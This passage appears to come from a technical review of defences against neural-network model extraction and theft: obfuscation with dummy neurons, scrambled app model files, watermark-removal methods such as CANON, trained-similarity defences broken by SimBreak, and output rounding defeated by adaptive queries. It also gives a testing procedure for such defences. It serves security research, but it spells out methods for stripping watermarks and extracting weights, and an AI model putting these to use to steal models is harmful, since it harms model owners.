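Marson, Hamburg and Handschuh (2022), in *Protection Of Neural Networks By Obfuscation Of Neural Network Architecture*, a patent application by the company Cryptography Research, describe dummy neurons and whole layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. The main attacker they have in mind measures a device's emissions. One of their dummy operations is

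ln(eˣ + 1) − x − ln(1 + e⁻ˣ),

which is zero for every x. To someone who sees only a power trace, these steps can look like real work. An attacker who has the weights and formulas can put in a few values of x and see that the answer is always zero. Likewise, if she replaces a layer that passes its inputs on unchanged with the identity, the output stays the same except for rounding errors.

### Model files inside apps

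Many phone apps contain a complete model file, which anyone can unpack. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that scrambles such files for TensorFlow Lite, a common system for running models on phones. The tool gives every layer a random name, moves the weights out of the file into the compiled software library that runs the model, and replaces the layers' true sizes with false ones. It also adds fake layers and fake shortcuts between layers. The modified library ignores the fakes, so the predictions stay the same. In tests on ten models, with 1,000 random inputs each, the outputs were identical to those of the original models.

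Zhou and colleagues tested five existing methods of reading models on ten models, before and after scrambling the files. Before scrambling, the three methods that convert a file to another format each worked on nine or ten models. The fourth, which reads the weights and structure from the loaded file, worked on all ten. The fifth, which searches for a similar public model, found the right one for eight. After scrambling, all five methods failed on every model.

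The fake layers contributed little to this result. Any one of the five changes, even renaming the layers, was enough to defeat the first four methods. The search for a similar public model still succeeded for eight models when the tool only added fake layers, and for two when it only moved the weights into the library.

These tests show that existing software couldn't read the files, but not that the additions would be hard to remove once someone could read them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reverse-engineer the compiled library by hand, though they expect this to take a lot of work. An attacker who understood the library could see which layers it ignores.

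Scrambling increased running time by only about 1% and memory use by about 20% on average. The 183-megabyte library grew by 9 to 126 megabytes because it needs separate code for each renamed layer, but the model files shrank to a few kilobytes.

Zhang and colleagues, who propose a rival defence, report that ModelObfuscator fails against attackers who analyse the app's code. They also point out that adding redundant parts doesn't make the models on different devices behave differently. An adversarial example made on one phone therefore works on all the others, even if the model's owner scrambled the files differently on each.

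### Removing injected neurons automatically

The best evidence on removal comes from research on white-box watermarks, which are secret messages that owners embed in a model's weights or internal activity so that they can later prove a stolen copy is theirs. In this research, the thief rather than the owner adds neurons that leave the model's output unchanged. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding these neurons can prevent the owner's proof. The attack reduced the verification of nine published watermarks to chance.

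Their injected neurons are of three kinds. Some have only zeros as incoming or outgoing weights. Others form groups whose contributions cancel, and the rest are parts of a real neuron that together do its work. The thief can also reorder and rescale the neurons. Applied to the toy network, these methods might give

f(x) = ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1) + ReLU(4x1 − 2x2 − 2) − ReLU(x1 + x2) + 4·ReLU(x2 − 2x1) − 4·ReLU(x2 − 2x1).

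The first two terms are P in two parts, and the last two cancel.

Yan and colleagues also developed a way to remove the added neurons, but it restored the watermark only when the defender had the original watermarked model. Jiang, Yu and colleagues describe a more successful method, CANON, in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026). CANON works on the channels of a convolutional network as well as on single neurons.

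1. Run the model on a set of test inputs and record when each channel is on and how strongly.
2. Group the channels that are on for the same inputs, and keep together those whose strengths are proportional.
3. Add up the outgoing weights in each group, allowing for the differences in scale.
4. If the total is close to zero in every layer that receives the group's output, delete the group. Otherwise, merge it into one channel with the combined weights.

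In the toy network, the output of the second part of P is always twice that of the first, so its outgoing weight of 1 counts as 2. The total is 1 + 2 = 3, which is P's original outgoing weight. For the cancelling pair, the total is 4 − 4 = 0, so CANON deletes both neurons.

Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on four common image networks trained on MNIST, with nine watermarks and five versions of the attack. The attacks added at least 20% more channels to each layer. In every case, the recovered weights matched the originals except possibly in the order and scale of the channels, and accuracy didn't change. Removal usually took around ten seconds. CANON removed nothing from unmodified versions of one of the networks.

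The match was checked against the original model, which someone stripping a stolen model wouldn't have. Without the original, most of the watermarks remained unreadable, with about half of their bits correct, as expected by chance. But many watermarks depend on the order of the channels, while a thief who wants a working base model can use recovered channels that are correct except for their order and scale.

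### Whether approximation makes removal harder

A near-identity wrapper is somewhat harder to find than an added layer that does nothing. Removing a layer that does nothing changes the output only by rounding errors, so the attacker can be sure of what she has found, whereas removing a near-identity wrapper changes some labels, and she has to judge whether the number is small enough. CANON would probably miss parasitic layers, because it looks for proportional channels within one layer, and a wrapper's channels need not be proportional to each other. Block replacement doesn't have this problem. Once the attacker has found the right block in a model file, deleting it restores the base model exactly, even if the wrapper was only approximately an identity.

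To prevent this, the owner has to change the base model's own weights, as Zhang and colleagues do in their defence, VeilNN. They argue that an attacker could find neurons that cancel exactly, for example with software that compresses networks, so they inject such neurons and then slightly perturb the layer's weights. An attacker who identifies and deletes all the injected neurons still has perturbed weights. The defence lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report a loss of 3.29% on average in one place and less than 2.5% in another, for roughly the same settings.

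They estimate that finding the injected neurons in a layer of n neurons takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, the number of subsets an attacker could try. The main text reports no attempt to find the neurons more efficiently. The search for signs in weight recovery also seemed to need 2ᵈ trials until researchers found a test that handles one neuron at a time.

The owner of a near-identity wrapper could instead train the wrapper and the base model together after inserting it. The base model's layers would adapt to the wrapper's distortion, so they would work slightly less well together once the wrapper was deleted. The attacker could probably repair this by training the shortened model to match the wrapped one, which she can run as often as she likes. She would then have a good model without a wrapper, but not the owner's original weights. The owner would also have to repeat the training for every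 new wrapper, which is unnecessary with parasitic layers.

Changing the weights differently on each device creates another risk, because an attacker with models from several devices could reconstruct the original weights statistically, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If each copy's weights had independent errors of 5%, averaging 100 copies would reduce the errors to about 0.5%. The attacker would first have to work out which weights correspond across the copies, so VeilNN also splits, merges and adds layers to give the copies different structures.

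## Testing a wrapper before relying on it

Much of the case for and against wrappers so far is based on reasoning about what an attacker could do. A model owner who wants to rely on a wrapper has to test it against real attacks or evaluate the supplier's tests.

### Before the attack

The tester first has to decide what would count as a break. An attack on a wrapped model can produce nothing useful, a working copy of the wrapped model, or the base model's own weights. A working copy would count as a break for an owner who sells predictions, but not for one who only wants to hide the base model's weights.

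The tester also has to specify whether the attacker sees numbers or only labels, how many decimals the numbers have, and whether the service rejects invalid inputs. In the toy network, that last detail alone determined whether she could recover P's weights.

The next tests measure the wrapper's drawbacks for users, starting with how often the wrapped model and the base model agree on inputs like those that users send. If the two disagree on 100 of 10,000 images, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%.

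A wrapper that changes outputs only slightly on average can still change single answers a lot. With the two-input wrapper in front, the toy network's output changes by about 0.07 on average over the unit square, but by 0.5 at the corner (1, 0). Random inputs rarely land near that corner, so the tester should search for the worst case by following the slope of the difference between the wrapped and unwrapped networks. This search can still miss the largest change, so its result is only a lower limit.

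Delay is easier to measure. The tester times both models on the hardware that will run them and reports the slowest responses as well as the average.

### Running the attack

A failed attack on the wrapped model means little unless the same attack works on the base model. The tester therefore runs the attack on the base model first, then repeats it on the wrapped model with the same access and at least as much time.

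A wrapper also makes the network deeper, which slows these attacks whether or not the new layers approximate the identity. A fair comparison would include an ordinary network with as many layers and neurons as the wrapped model. If both are equally hard to extract, the owner could get the same protection from a deeper base model. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster and colleagues attribute some improvements reported in earlier work to unfair comparisons, such as those between networks of different sizes or between networks trained on random data and on standard benchmarks.

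Unlike a real attacker, the tester knows the true weights, so she can check after each stage whether the attack has found real critical points, calculated the right rows, grouped them by neuron and chosen the right signs. If the attack fails, she knows at which stage, and can ask whether a small change to that stage would fix it.

The tester then has to let the attacker adapt the attack to the wrapper. The attacker should know everything about the defence except the weights and any random choices made for this particular model. An attack on a parasitic layer could use the fact that all the units in a channel share a filter, or start from outputs that the wrapper doesn't cover.

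The tester should report the number of queries, the running time and the hardware with each result, and repeat the whole test with newly trained base models and wrappers. If the attack fails against all three wrappers tested, it could still succeed against up to 63% of wrappers made with the same recipe (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). This limit falls to 26% after ten failures out of ten, and to about 10% after 30 out of 30.

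The test also needs a control that degrades the model's outputs for users as much as the wrapper does but adds no decoy boundaries. One candidate is a fixed linear map close to the identity that changes as many labels as the wrapper does. Another is random noise in the outputs. If either control hinders the attack as much as the wrapper does, the protection doesn't come from the decoys.

Adapting the attack takes the most work of any step in this procedure and is the easiest to skip, but it reversed the result in two recent cases.

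### Making neurons similar

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, protect a network by training its neurons to resemble one another. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_task + λ·Σ ‖W_i − W_j‖²,

where W_i and W_j are the incoming weights of two neurons in the same layer and the sum runs over chosen pairs. A larger λ makes the neurons more alike but leaves less freedom to fit the data. The owner can apply the penalty to only the first layer, since the attack needs that layer to reach the others, or to only some of the pairs. A layer with eight neurons has 28 pairs, for instance, and the owner might penalise 14 of them. The finished network runs exactly as fast as before.

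The idea is that similar neurons switch on and off together. At a critical point, the change of slope would then mix the weights of several neurons, and the attacker couldn't separate them.

Kurian and Aysu tested 13 networks, seven of them trained on MNIST. The existing attack took between 14 minutes and four hours on the unprotected versions and did not succeed on the protected ones within 48 hours. The accuracy of the MNIST networks changed by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. They give no figure for agreement, which matters because the owner has to retrain the network.

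The baseline times probably cover only the first hidden layer. The results list 12,560 parameters for networks with two, three and eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, which is the number of weights and biases in the first hidden layer alone (784 × 16 + 16). Foerster and colleagues, who developed the attack, couldn't get past the third of eight such layers.

Kurian and Aysu also offer a formula for the attacker's chance of success, so an owner can judge a network without running attacks for days. The formula measures the share of inputs at which one neuron of a pair is on and the other is off. For one of the MNIST networks, this share fell from 0.74 to 0.0017 with the defence.

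But an attacker can choose inputs on a neuron's boundary, so she doesn't need random inputs to land between two boundaries. For example, two neurons that receive x1 + x2 and 1.1x1 + x2, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, are in different states on only about 2.5% of inputs. At (0.5, −0.5), the first neuron is just switching, while the second receives 0.05. If the attacker moves x1 by 0.001, the second neuron's input changes by only 0.0011, so it stays on and she measures the first neuron alone. She can do this almost anywhere on the first neuron's boundary if her steps are small enough.

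Another weakness of the penalty is that rescaling neurons can lower it. The toy network's neurons P and Q have weights (2, −1) and (1, 1), so their penalty is 1² + 2² = 5. Dividing both neurons' weights and biases by 10, and multiplying their outgoing weights by 10, reduces the penalty to 0.05 without changing the function. This makes no difference to the attacker, because she recovers weights only up to scale. Kurian and Aysu report that one network's weights shrank from a range of ±2.5 to ±0.2, and rescaling may account for some of that.

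### A different way of grouping the measurements

Wu, Liu and colleagues checked directly whether the protected neurons switch together. They ran the attack's search for critical points on six protected MNIST networks, then took small steps from each point in 1,571 directions. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, no step crossed the boundaries of two first-layer neurons. With steps of 0.0001, a step crossed two boundaries 15 times in about 300,000 tries on one network and never on the other five.

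So the attack measured single neurons correctly but failed at the next stage, when it had to decide which measurements came from the same neuron.

The original program divides each row of weights by one of its entries to remove the unknown scale, then counts how many entries agree between rows. For 784 inputs, ten matching entries are enough, even if the other 774 differ. The count can include the entry used for the division, which always matches. The test works for ordinary networks, whose neurons rarely agree on ten entries by chance, but neurons trained to be similar often do.

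Suppose two rows are (1, 0.5, −0.4, 0.8) and (2, 1, −0.8, 1.4). Dividing each by its first entry gives

- (1, 0.5, −0.4, 0.8)
- (1, 0.5, −0.4, 0.7)

A rule that requires three matches would assign both rows to one neuron. Such errors spread, because the program puts everything connected by a chain of matches into one group. In the four protected networks where Wu, Liu and colleagues examined the groups, all the first-layer neurons ended up in one group. The unprotected versions had no wrong matches.

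Their replacement, SimBreak, compares whole rows. For two rows p and q, it finds the factor c that brings c·q closest to p and calculates the remaining mismatch,

‖p − c·q‖ / ‖p‖.

In the example, c is about 0.52 and the mismatch is 6%. Two measurements of the same neuron would differ only by numerical error, which is far smaller. SimBreak also checks that the same factor fits the biases, which distinguishes neurons whose boundaries are parallel. This check would also help against a wrapper, since some decoys may run almost parallel to real boundaries.

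With this one change, recovery of the first layer's weights rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks. The largest relative error was 2^−22.27, or about 0.0000002. The attack needed only about 27 critical points for a layer of eight neurons and 200 for a layer of 64.

Making the neurons more similar would probably not fix the defence. If two neurons had identical weights and biases, they would act as one neuron, and the attacker could use a single recovered row for both.

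Wu, Liu and colleagues recovered the first layer's weights only up to scale and sign. They did not recover the later layers or build a copy of any of the networks. If only the first layer is protected, the later ones would be easier to recover, so a complete extraction seems likely for the shallower networks, but it remains to be shown.

The 48-hour limit was therefore a poor measure of the defence's strength. According to Kurian and Aysu, when the program finds fewer groups than there are neurons, it collects more critical points and groups them again. Collecting more points did not fix the faulty rule, so running the program for another week would probably have changed nothing. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security. In NC State's press release about the work, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025), Aysu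 also expected people to find a way around such measures eventually.

Both groups call *Train to Defend* the first dedicated defence against these attacks, but Chabanne and colleagues had already proposed parasitic layers in 2020 against four attacks from the same family, including the one by Carlini and colleagues. Kurian and Aysu list deceptive neurons and extra layers among other possible defences, but not parasitic layers. *Train to Defend* has the better claim to have been tested against a real attack, since the conference version of the parasitic-layers paper calls its countermeasure "simple but effective" without running an attack against it.

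### Rounding the outputs

The other case is a much simpler defence, in which the service rounds its outputs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues had already found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimals weakened their attacks, but these still did far better than retraining on labels alone.

In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student report from an MIT course, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja (2026) tested rounding against the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues. With no appreciable rounding, the attack recovered eight of nine small networks. When the service rounded to steps of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the attack recovered none, because it relies on output changes of around 10⁻¹¹. No user would notice such fine rounding, so the defence appeared to have no drawback.

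The attacker can get around rounding by querying points farther apart. Along the line x2 = 1, the toy network's output is 5x1 − 7 for x1 above 1. Suppose the service rounds outputs to two decimals. At x1 = 1.9995 and x1 = 2.0005, it returns 3.00 both times, so the slope looks like zero. At 1.5 and 2.5, it returns 0.50 and 5.50, which gives the correct slope of 5.

If she goes too far, she crosses a corner. At 0.5 and 3.5, the outputs are −1.50 and 10.50, which gives a slope of 4. She can detect the corner by querying the midpoint, where a straight line would give 4.50 but the service returns 3.00.

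Noman and colleagues automated this. Their program widens the interval until the output has changed by at least 64 rounding steps, and narrows it when the midpoint doesn't fit. A change of 64 steps gives a slope accurate to within about 1.5%. If the program can't reach 64 steps, it accepts as few as four.

The table shows the results, with the average change in output given relative to the average size of the output. Noman and colleagues ran the original attack on nine networks and their own attack on six.

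| Rounding step (approx.) | Change in output (approx.) | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | not reported | not run | 5 of 6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

Rounding still helps the owner, because it makes the copies much less exact. The adapted attack counts as a success if the copy's average error is less than half the average size of the output. This standard is loose, because a copy that always returned zero would score 1 on the same scale. The best copies had an error of about 10⁻⁴ under the finest rounding, whereas the 2020 attack is accurate to about eight decimals on unrounded outputs.

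With coarser rounding, the attacker needs intervals so long that they nearly always contain a corner. Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding to steps of 8 × 10⁻³ is safe, but in a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack produced a copy with about 11% error at that setting. The networks were also tiny, with at most about 3,300 parameters.

Because of this limit on the length of the intervals, rounding might work better when combined with a wrapper's closely spaced decoys. To find out, the tester would again have to let the attacker adapt, for instance by fitting the wrapper's shared filters to many imprecise measurements at once.

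Both defences broke one step of an existing program while the outputs still contained the information the attacker needed. Parasitic layers are meant to interfere with the grouping of critical points, the same stage that *Train to Defend* disrupted. If the 2020 attack failed on a network with parasitic layers, that failure alone would be weak evidence that the network could resist an attacker who expects a wrapper.

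### A test sheet for the LeNet wrapper

The sheet below applies the procedure to one of the wrappers Chabanne and colleagues tested on LeNet. The wrapper covers 256 outputs of the second convolutional layer, has limited biases and no batch normalisation, and was trained with noise of 0.2. "Blank" means the published work gives no result.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Secret | The base model's weights and architecture |
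| Attacker's access | Queries and outputs; no access to the model file or device |
| Accuracy | 98.78% without the wrapper, 98.69% with it |
| Agreement with the base model | Blank (between 97.47% and 99.91% if the test set had 10,000 images) |
| Worst-case change in the output | Blank |
| Added delay | Blank (at most 76,800 extra multiplications per image, by calculation) |
| Attack on the unwrapped model | Blank |
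| Same attack on the wrapped model | Blank |
| Adapted attack | Blank |
| Queries and time needed | Blank |
| Repeated training runs | Blank |
| Noise control | Blank |
| Indirect evidence | 24.5% of 200 adversarial examples undone |

Anyone with the two models could fill in agreement, worst-case change and delay in an afternoon. Attacking the unwrapped model was harder in 2021 because the attacks of the time couldn't handle LeNet's pooling layers. Chabanne and colleagues left such layers out of their analysis. Newer attacks can handle them, so this entry can now be filled in too.

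A tester could start with a smaller experiment. The base model could be a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, one of the sizes that Kurian and Aysu used. The wrapper could treat the first layer's 16 outputs as a 4 × 4 square and apply two convolutions with 3 × 3 filters, the first with two channels and the second with one. Without biases, this adds 48 ReLU units but only 36 weights. The tester could run current attacks on the base model, the wrapped model and an ordinary network with hidden layers of 16, 32, 16 and 16 neurons, then give the attacker the wrapper's design and repeat the attacks.
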